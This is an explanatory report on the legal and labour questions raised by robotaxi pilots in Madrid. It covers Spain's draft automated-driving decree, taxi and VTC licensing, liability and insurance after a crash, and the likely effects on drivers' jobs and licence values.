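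### Spain's draft decree on automated driving

European approval gives a vehicle access to the market, but each member state decides how people may use the vehicle on its roads. Spain's government has drafted a royal decree to set these rules. A version that circulated with its number and date still blank would amend both the traffic code and the vehicle regulations.

The decree would allow fully automated vehicles on public roads and treat the driving system as the driver while it is active. The people inside would then have no driver's duties, so a passenger in the front seat could watch a film. Cars that only assist a human driver would stay under the existing rules.

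A driving system can't pay a fine, so the draft requires a "system holder" to ensure that the system obeys the traffic rules. The holder is the person or company under whose name the system is listed in the vehicle register. The draft does not reserve this role for the developer, so either WeRide or AVOMO could presumably take it on.

To put a driverless van on the road, the holder would have to go through these steps:

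1. Obtain European approval of the driving system under Regulation 2022/1426.
2. Have a technical service appointed by the DGT certify that the system follows Spanish traffic rules. The DGT could also allow holders to certify their own systems.
3. Tell the DGT on which roads, in what light and in what weather the system can drive, and describe the tests behind this claim.
4. Prove that it has insurance, including cover for a failure of the system.
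5. Obtain a circulation permit from the DGT that lists the system's functions and its operational design domain.

The holder would then have 48 hours to report any change in the system's functions, compared with 15 days for an ordinary owner reporting a change to a car.

The draft would also clarify that remote operators are not driving when they suggest a manoeuvre or ask the van to stop. The system would have to reject any suggestion that endangered other people. These rules would make it easier for one person to supervise several vans. However, another clause allows an operator to take control when the system cannot continue, so the DGT would still have to explain how the two roles fit together.

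Even if the decree is adopted quickly, driverless taxis might not follow soon. The technical service can only certify a system according to a manual that the DGT has yet to publish, and the draft gives the DGT up to 24 months to publish it. If the decree took effect on 1 January 2027, the deadline would be the beginning of 2029. The DGT could finish much earlier, but until it did, nobody could get the ordinary permit, and companies could still run driverless cars only as tests.

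The decree is already late, since the draft has it entering into force in 2025. One undated edition of the DGT's list of planned rules, *Normativa en elaboración*, includes the decree, but two others omit it. All three still list a decree on vulnerable road users that the government approved in June 2026, so they are probably older than that. The omission may mean that the project had stalled, or only that it had moved to another stage.

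The June 2026 decree, *Real Decreto 518/2026, de 24 de junio* (2026), amended the same traffic code but dealt with the protection of vulnerable road users. *El coche autónomo pide paso en España* (Fuentes, 2026) reported on 24 November that José López-Tafall, director general of the carmakers' association ANFAC, had asked the government to speed up the changes needed for commercial deployment, at a congress on automated vehicles in Zaragoza. ANFAC has an interest in faster rules, but it would hardly have asked for changes that were already in force, so the decree making them was almost certainly still pending in early December.

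Opponents of robotaxis might also use international law to challenge the decree in court. The government bases the draft partly on article 34 bis of the Vienna treaty on road traffic. That article, in force since July 2022, allows an automated system to satisfy the requirement that every vehicle have a driver, as long as the system complies with technical rules and national law. Spain has never ratified the Vienna treaty and is instead bound by the older Geneva treaty, which also requires a driver but has no equivalent of article 34 bis. But a challenge is unlikely to stop the decree. The United States is also a party to the Geneva treaty, and Waymo runs driverless cars there.

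### The Sustainable Mobility Law

The Sustainable Mobility Law (Ley 9/2025), in force since 4 December 2025, offers another possible route. According to the law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo's *Boletín Automoción y Movilidad Sostenible* (2026), it provides for a controlled test space, or "sandbox", for mobility pilot projects. In a sandbox, the authorities let a company try a new service for a limited time under supervision, often with relief from rules that would otherwise prevent it.

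None of the three partners has said it is using the sandbox, though a robotaxi service seems a natural candidate for it. The firm's account of the law does not mention any general right to run driverless taxis, and a national sandbox might leave the regional licensing rules unchanged. The law could help a driverless pilot later, but it offers little reason to expect paid rides in December.

### Taxi and VTC licences

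The Madrid region regulates road transport entirely within its territory. *Decreto 271/2023, de 20 de diciembre* (2023), which changed the region's taxi regulation, cites the Spanish constitution and the region's statute of autonomy as the source of this power. Municipalities issue taxi licences. A private-hire (VTC) car needs an authorisation under the region's 1998 urban transport law to carry passengers around Madrid.

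A VTC authorisation is the more obvious choice for a car that customers book through Uber, but the supply is limited. The Comunidad de Madrid explained in an impact report on its VTC rules that only authorisations that existed when the law changed could still be used for urban rides. The regional government has also ruled out new ones for its robotaxi pilot, so the partners would have to use authorisations that somebody already holds.

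Getting VTC authorisations for a fleet of 20 vans should not be difficult. The region had about 9,000 when the government approved its VTC regulation, according to miracorredor.tv's *El primer Reglamento regional de Vehículos de Transporte con Conductor (VTC)*, so the fleet would need about one in every 450. AVOMO's parent, Moove Cars, runs VTC cars in Spain and presumably has some authorisations to spare. A larger fleet would be more expensive, because ordinary cars could not use the authorisations assigned to robotaxis.

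#### With a safety operator

A VTC licence assumes that the vehicle has a driver, and under the DGT's test rules the safety operator counts as the driver even while the system steers. If the operator also meets the region's requirements for VTC drivers, the van seems to fit the licence fairly well.

Two difficulties remain. The region would have to accept a test vehicle for a VTC authorisation, which may be a problem if the vans have only temporary plates. The DGT would also have to accept that a van can still be on test while it earns money. Its instruction has no rule on fares, so paid rides are not clearly forbidden. But a daily paid service open to anyone with the Uber app would look less like a test.

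CMS believes Spain does not allow commercial uses above Level 2, so the DGT might refuse. But the regional government wants the pilot, and both difficulties concern how officials apply existing rules. If the authorities agreed, a supervised paid service could probably open without waiting for the national decree.

#### Without anyone in the driver's seat

A driverless van does not ordinarily fit the VTC licence. WeRide could argue that its driving system is the driver, but Spain has not adopted the decree that would treat it as one, and even the draft does so only for specified traffic rules. The partners could also point to a remote operator, who counts as the driver during tests. This argument is better but still weak, because the region wrote its VTC rules for cars with a person at the wheel.

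Those rules also require a company to have at least 75 drivers for every 100 authorisations, according to miracorredor.tv's *La Comunidad de Madrid prepara la aprobación del primer Reglamento de VTC*. A firm with only 20 authorisations, all for driverless vans, would still need 15 drivers. A company with 1,000 authorisations could meet the requirement with 750 drivers and run up to 250 cars without drivers. The rule would thus favour large VTC companies that replace part of their fleet with robotaxis over a firm that runs only robotaxis.

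Taxi licensing poses a similar problem. Madrid's city council included an exam for the municipal taxi driver's permit in its plans for a new taxi ordinance (Ayuntamiento de Madrid, 2025). A safety operator could take this exam, but a driving system could not. Before a car without a safety operator could work as a taxi, the authorities would have to decide who, if anyone, needs the permit.

### The legal form of the regional pilot

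The regional government does not seem to have published a decree, an order or a call for applications for its pilot since Ayuso announced it in September. An opinion article in El Español was still calling for rules on 2 December, which suggests there were none yet.

If the pilot uses supervised vans, an agreement with the companies and confirmation that existing VTC authorisations cover the vans might be enough. For driverless vans, the regional government would need an exception to the requirement for a driver. It can amend its own VTC regulation by decree, and could ask the regional parliament, where Ayuso's party has a majority, to change the 1998 law. National transport law might still limit what the region could allow.

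The pilot needs both the region and the DGT to agree. The region issues the transport licences that the partners need to sell rides, and the DGT permits driverless tests. The two authorities had apparently not announced a joint arrangement by early December.

### One crash, with and without an operator

Spanish journalists and commentators have paid particular attention to liability and insurance after a crash. Hombrados (2026), in *Madrid ensayará los coches autónomos entre dudas sobre accidentes, seguros y responsabilidad*, reported for the public broadcaster RTVE that the Madrid tests were raising doubts about both. El Español's *¿Quién será responsable si un robotaxi tiene un accidente?* (2026) had predicted in August that robotaxis would make Spain rethink some of its traditional liability and insurance rules.

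Suppose a GXR is driving itself through the roundabout in northern Madrid. It turns towards its exit and knocks down the motorcyclist, who breaks a leg. The injury is worth €90,000 in compensation, and the damage to the motorcycle comes to €6,000.

The existing law works reasonably well if there is a safety operator in the van. Under Spain's motor liability law of 2004, a driver must compensate injured people even if they cannot prove the driver was at fault. The exceptions are crashes caused solely by the victim or by force majeure unrelated to driving or the vehicle. A vehicle defect does not count as force majeure, so the driver would still be liable if a software error caused the crash.

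A court would probably treat the safety operator as the driver. The motorcyclist could claim the €90,000 directly from the van's insurer. If the court found the motorcyclist 25% to blame for passing too fast, it could reduce the sum to €67,500. An injured passenger in the van could claim on the same basis.

Compensation for the damage to the motorcycle is harder to recover, because for that claim the motorcyclist has to show that someone was at fault. The recorder and the sensor data would help establish whether the operator had time to brake. If AVOMO employed the operator, it would normally be liable for the operator's negligence. If a software fault caused the crash, the insurer could pay the motorcyclist and then try to recover the money from WeRide.

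If the driver's seat is empty and the DGT has required a remote operator, that operator is legally the driver, and the motorcyclist could make much the same claim. The insurer would normally pay, although it may seem unfair to blame an operator who had no chance to prevent the crash.

The law is least clear if there is no operator at all, because the motor liability law is written for vehicles with a driver. The draft decree would make the system the driver for traffic purposes and the holder responsible for its compliance, but it does not amend the motor liability law. A court would have to decide whether the holder, the owner or the permit holder takes the driver's place.

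The motorcyclist would probably still receive compensation. The DGT requires €10 million of liability cover for the later test phases, more than 100 times the cost of this crash, and an insurer would find it hard to argue that a policy for driverless tests excludes a crash because the car had no driver. The longer dispute would be among the companies and their insurers.

The motorcyclist could also claim against WeRide for a defective product. The motorcyclist would have to prove that the driving system was defective and that the defect caused the injury, which is difficult when WeRide has most of the data. A new EU directive on product liability makes such claims easier because it explicitly covers software and lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it, but it applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after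 that date. The vans on Madrid's streets since September may therefore remain under the older rules.

Removing the operator would shift more of the legal risk from the company that employs the operators to the company that develops the software. WeRide and AVOMO can divide the cost by contract, but they have not published their agreement.

### Permissions needed at each stage

In the table below, "pending" means that existing law seems to provide a way to get permission, but the partners have not announced that they have it. "No legal basis yet" means that the authorities would first have to change the rules. The insurance entries assume that the partners have the cover the DGT requires for a test permit.

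| Permission | Tests with an operator | Free public rides with an operator | Paid rides with an operator | Paid driverless rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European approval of the driving system | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed under a test permit | Pending |
| DGT permission to use the roads | Held | Pending, unless the test plan already includes the public | Pending | No legal basis yet, except as a test |
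| Taxi or VTC licence | Not needed | Probably not needed | Pending | No legal basis yet |
| Place in the regional pilot | Not needed | Pending, if the region requires it | Pending, if the region requires it | No legal basis yet |
| Insurance | Held | Held, if the policy covers passengers | Pending | Pending |

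## Taxi and ride-hailing drivers in Madrid

The Madrid region has more than 16,000 taxis and about 9,000 ride-hailing cars (VTCs). The 20 robotaxi test vans are too few to affect drivers' incomes noticeably. The dispute is mostly about what happens if the robotaxi fleet grows and who will own the licences it needs.

### Licences and drivers

The Madrid region had more than 16,000 taxi licences in November 2023, according to Periódico Avenida (2023). Each licence covers one vehicle, and the capital's fleet has around 15,000 vehicles. Municipalities grant the licences, but the region can set rules on the maximum number. A newcomer will therefore usually have to buy a licence from someone leaving the trade. The city council records licence transfers on its open-data site, datos.madrid.es.

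The number of VTC cars has grown much faster. In an older count published by Noudiari, the news agency EFE found 4,308 VTC licences in Madrid, less than half of today's number. The rules then called for one VTC for every 30 taxis, and Madrid now has roughly one for every 1.8.

*El transporte urbano entra en una nueva era con menos taxis* (Otero, 2026) reported in September that the number of taxis per VTC had also fallen across Spain, from 5.8 in 2018 to 2.2. The number of taxi licences was falling slowly. Relations between the two trades were still difficult but much less tense than before.

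The number of people with a VTC driver's permit also rose quickly in 2026, but for a different reason. A regional decree in force since January 2024 requires drivers to hold a permit, and companies have had to employ only permit holders since October 2026.

| Date in 2026 | VTC driver's permits in the Madrid region |
|---|---|
| 10 April | More than 6,700 |
| 15 June | 10,490 |
| 1 October | Nearly 20,000 |

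*Madrid roza los 20.000 VTC acreditados para trabajar* (Herrera Nieto, 2026) gives the October figure. Many of the people counted were already driving, so it does not mean that the workforce tripled in six months. Almost half of the permits issued by June went to drivers who had proved their experience instead of taking the exam. In June, the Comunidad de Madrid (2026) estimated that about 18,000 drivers would need a permit, which is probably a better guide to the size of the workforce. That is two drivers per car, presumably because many cars are used for more than one shift.

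### The effect of 20 or 300 vans

The table shows how many rides a robotaxi fleet could take from the region's 25,000 taxis and VTC cars if every robotaxi passenger would otherwise have used one of them and the loss were spread evenly among them. The rides per van, for 12-hour and 24-hour service, come from the earlier calculation of one car's earnings.

| Robotaxi fleet | Share of the trade's cars | Robotaxi rides per day | Loss per taxi or VTC car |
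|---|---|---|---|
| 20 vans, 12 rides each | 0.08% | 240 | One ride every 104 days |
| 300 vans, 25 rides each | 1.2% | 7,500 | One ride every 3 days |
| 1,500 vans, 25 rides each | 6% | 37,500 | 1.5 rides a day |

A fleet of 20 vans would take about one ride from a driver every three and a half months, a far smaller effect than that of a rainy week or a football match. Even the effect of 300 vans on an average driver's income would be hard to detect. A fleet of 1,500 would be a serious competitor, but 1,500 is the EU's yearly limit for one vehicle type approved as a small series.

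Losses could be larger than the average in particular places. If all 300 vans worked in one part of the city where 3,000 taxis and VTC cars found most of their passengers, each of those cars would lose 2.5 rides a day. For a driver who normally has 15, that would be a sixth of the day's work. Drivers could move to other districts, but they would compete with the drivers already working there.

The regional government will not create new authorisations for its pilot, so a robotaxi that needs one would have to take it from an ordinary VTC car, which would be withdrawn. That car's passengers would look for other rides, so the remaining drivers would lose fewer rides than the table suggests. The two people who drove the withdrawn car would lose the most.

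### Jobs in a robotaxi fleet

The first phase in Madrid could create slightly more driving jobs than it replaces, because each van would have a safety operator in the driver's seat. Under the working hours assumed earlier for WeRide's costs, filling that seat for 12 hours a day takes 2.4 people, so 20 vans would employ about 49 operators. The same number of VTC cars has about 40 drivers.

VTC drivers would be obvious candidates for this work, especially if paid rides require a VTC driver's permit. The exam for that permit has 60 questions on Spanish, navigation devices, routes, first aid, accessibility and public service. A former VTC driver would still need to learn to supervise the driving system.

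Safety operator jobs end when the cars start running without an operator, so a driver who takes one is unlikely to keep it for a whole career.

The vans would still need depot workers. At AVOMO's American staffing level of about one employee for every two vehicles, 300 vans would need around 150 people. Some of these jobs would not be new, since ordinary VTC cars also need cleaning and repairs.

Remote operators would also stay, but each can supervise several vans. The next table compares the jobs in a fleet of 300 vans that runs day and night, based on AVOMO's American staffing and the two supervision ratios WeRide has reported in China.

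| Jobs for 300 vans | With safety operators | Driverless, 10 vans per remote operator | Driverless, 40 vans per remote operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety operators | 1,460 | 0 | 0 |
| Remote operators | Not estimated | 150 | 40 |
| Depot and dispatch staff | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 1,610 or more | 300 | 190 |

A fleet of 300 ordinary VTC cars needs about 600 drivers. Replacing those cars with driverless vans would eliminate a net 300 to 400 jobs, or around 2% of the region's VTC workforce. A supervised fleet of 300 is unlikely ever to exist because it would lose too much money.

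The new jobs may not suit the drivers who lose their work. Depot mechanics and cleaners work fixed hours in one place, while some people drive for a living because they like being on the road alone. The remote jobs may not be in Madrid, since the partners have not announced where those staff will be based.

The region's minimum of 75 drivers for every 100 VTC authorisations would protect few jobs at first. A company with 100 cars and the average of two drivers per car could dismiss more than half of its drivers without breaking the rule.

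### What other cities can tell Madrid

The best way to test these estimates would be to look at drivers' earnings in cities where robotaxis already carry many passengers, such as Guangzhou or San Francisco. WeRide's published figures can't be used for this because they include the number of rides per car, but not how many passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi, walked or stayed at home.

A fall in drivers' earnings after robotaxis arrived could have other causes, such as changes in fuel prices, tourism or the number of human drivers. A convincing study would compare drivers who work mainly inside the robotaxi area with similar drivers outside it, before and after the service opened. It would also have to follow drivers who moved to another district or left the trade. Otherwise, average earnings could look stable only because the lowest earners had quit.

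AVOMO's work in Austin and Atlanta is more useful for estimating the number of depot jobs, since the company would do the same work in Madrid. But the American fleets are much larger than 20 vans. Even a small depot needs a manager and a night shift, so the first Madrid fleet may employ more people per van.

The arrival of thousands of competing VTC cars did not drive most taxis off the road in Spain. Crónica Económica reported 61,895 taxi licences nationwide and 3.1 taxis for every VTC, apparently for the end of 2024, which implies about 20,000 VTC cars. An older EFE count found just over 9,000. Taxi licences still grew by 1.5% in the latest year of the Crónica figures, although they have since started to fall.

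That experience is only partly reassuring. Owners can keep their licences in use and still earn less than before, which a count of licences would not show. VTC cars also gave work to thousands of new drivers, including some who might otherwise have driven taxis. A driverless fleet would compete for the same passengers without providing those driving jobs.

### Why owners and drivers have different interests

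Taxi licences are limited in number, and owners can sell them. The price of a licence depends on what buyers expect it to earn, so the prospect of competition from robotaxis could cost owners money before the robotaxis carry any passengers.

Suppose that a licence brings its owner €8,000 a year more than the same work would pay without one, and that buyers want a return of 6%. If they expect this advantage to last forever, the licence is worth:

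8,000 / 0.06 = €133,000

If they come to believe that robotaxis will end the advantage in ten years, it is worth:

8,000 × (1 − 1.06^−10) / 0.06 = €59,000

The owner has lost more than half of the licence's value, although this year's income is unchanged. These numbers are invented, but this kind of loss explains why an owner close to retirement who was counting on selling the licence might oppose even a test with 20 vans.

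The same limit could make VTC authorisations more valuable. A robotaxi operator that cannot get a new authorisation has to buy or rent an existing one, or work with a company that holds some. Companies that hold authorisations would gain, while their drivers could lose their jobs. Taxi owners could also gain if the law let them put a driverless car on their own licence and run it day and night. An employed taxi driver who doesn't own a licence would have no such asset.

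### Taxi associations

The most hostile recent statement comes from the association Élite Taxi Costa del Sol in Málaga, where the city council and Bolt plan to introduce autonomous VTC cars early in 2027. *Malaga's taxi drivers oppose arrival of driverless ride-hailing vehicles* (Lillo, 2026) reported on 3 December that the association had accused the council of promoting "covert competition" and was considering going to court.

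The association argues that the council would be spending public money to help a private company test its product while failing to fix traffic jams and infrequent buses. It also says that only companies that provide the public taxi service may use the word "taxi" in their advertising. That objection could matter in Madrid, where people call the vans robotaxis, but if it succeeded, the companies might only have to choose another name.

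Its claim that this kind of transport "has already failed" in better-equipped cities is weak. Cruise stopped its driverless operations, but Waymo and WeRide have expanded theirs. The complaint about public money is stronger, because a city that pays for a trial should be able to explain what residents get in return.

The Federación Profesional del Taxi in Madrid wants to keep the ban on renting out taxi licences, according to comments in a report by the Comité Madrileño de Transporte por Carretera, a regional road transport committee. The federation complains that some firms claim to manage other people's licences but are really renting them, and it supports taking the licence away in such cases.

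The ban would stop a fleet operator from renting a few hundred taxi licences and assigning them to driverless vans, though the federation was not writing about robotaxis. A licence owner can still use a leased car, so if the law one day accepted driverless taxis, an owner might be able to lease a robotaxi and keep control of the licence.

This may be close to what part of the trade wants. El Español's guest column of 2 December demanded in its title that the authorities regulate now, and rejected "shortcuts" in automating taxis. Its wording is compatible with automated taxis if the rules come first. This position is much more moderate than the one in Málaga, and the regional government could more easily accommodate it in its pilot.

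### VTC companies, employees and Uber

AVOMO's parent, Moove Cars, already runs VTC cars in Spain, so it can use robotaxis where they are profitable and keep human drivers elsewhere. A smaller VTC company without a technology partner is in a weaker position, though it could still benefit from selling or renting out its authorisations.

VTC drivers have more reason to worry. Diario de Navarra's *Los robotaxis ponen en jaque al sector en España* (2026) reported in October that people in the trade feared job losses and that the companies expected robotaxis to be cheaper than drivers. Hombrados included the effect on employment among the doubts about the Madrid tests. A union for VTC employees could ask for retraining, priority for the safety operator and depot jobs, or a guarantee against dismissal. It would have the most leverage now, while the partners still need people with VTC permits in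 the front seat.

Uber and AVOMO seem to have said little publicly about drivers' jobs in Madrid. Their best argument would probably be that robotaxis attract new passengers as well as taking existing ones. If one in three robotaxi rides would not otherwise have happened, 300 vans providing 7,500 rides a day would take 5,000 of them from taxis and VTC cars.

However, new passengers usually come for a lower fare or a shorter wait, and WeRide's rides in Abu Dhabi are no cheaper than ordinary Uber rides. If the companies keep what they save on wages instead of lowering fares, demand will grow less and drivers will lose more of their existing work. Uber still needs nearly all of its human drivers, though, because the robotaxi zone covers only 25 square kilometres and trips outside it require a driver.

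### The regional government

The Comunidad de Madrid already supported automated vehicles before the September announcement. In September 2025 it was preparing a working group on them for a future mobility law. At a conference in April 2026, its transport minister, Jorge Rodrigo, presented them as a way to reduce accidents and improve traffic flow (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026).

The government has also tried to reassure the existing trades by inviting taxi representatives and VTC companies into the pilot. Its refusal to grant new licences protects the people who own the current ones but does much less for employed drivers, because an owner can keep the licence and replace the driver.

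The government has been more generous to its metro drivers. In July 2026 Ayuso presented the first of 48 automatic trains for Line 6, which are due to enter service during 2027. The Comunidad de Madrid (2026) promised to retrain the line's drivers and move them to other lines without destroying "a single job". The metro can keep that promise because one public employer runs the whole network and has other trains for them to drive. VTC drivers work for private companies and many taxi drivers work for themselves, so a similar promise to them would need money or a legal obligation on the robotaxi operators, and the terms announced for the regional pilot include neither.
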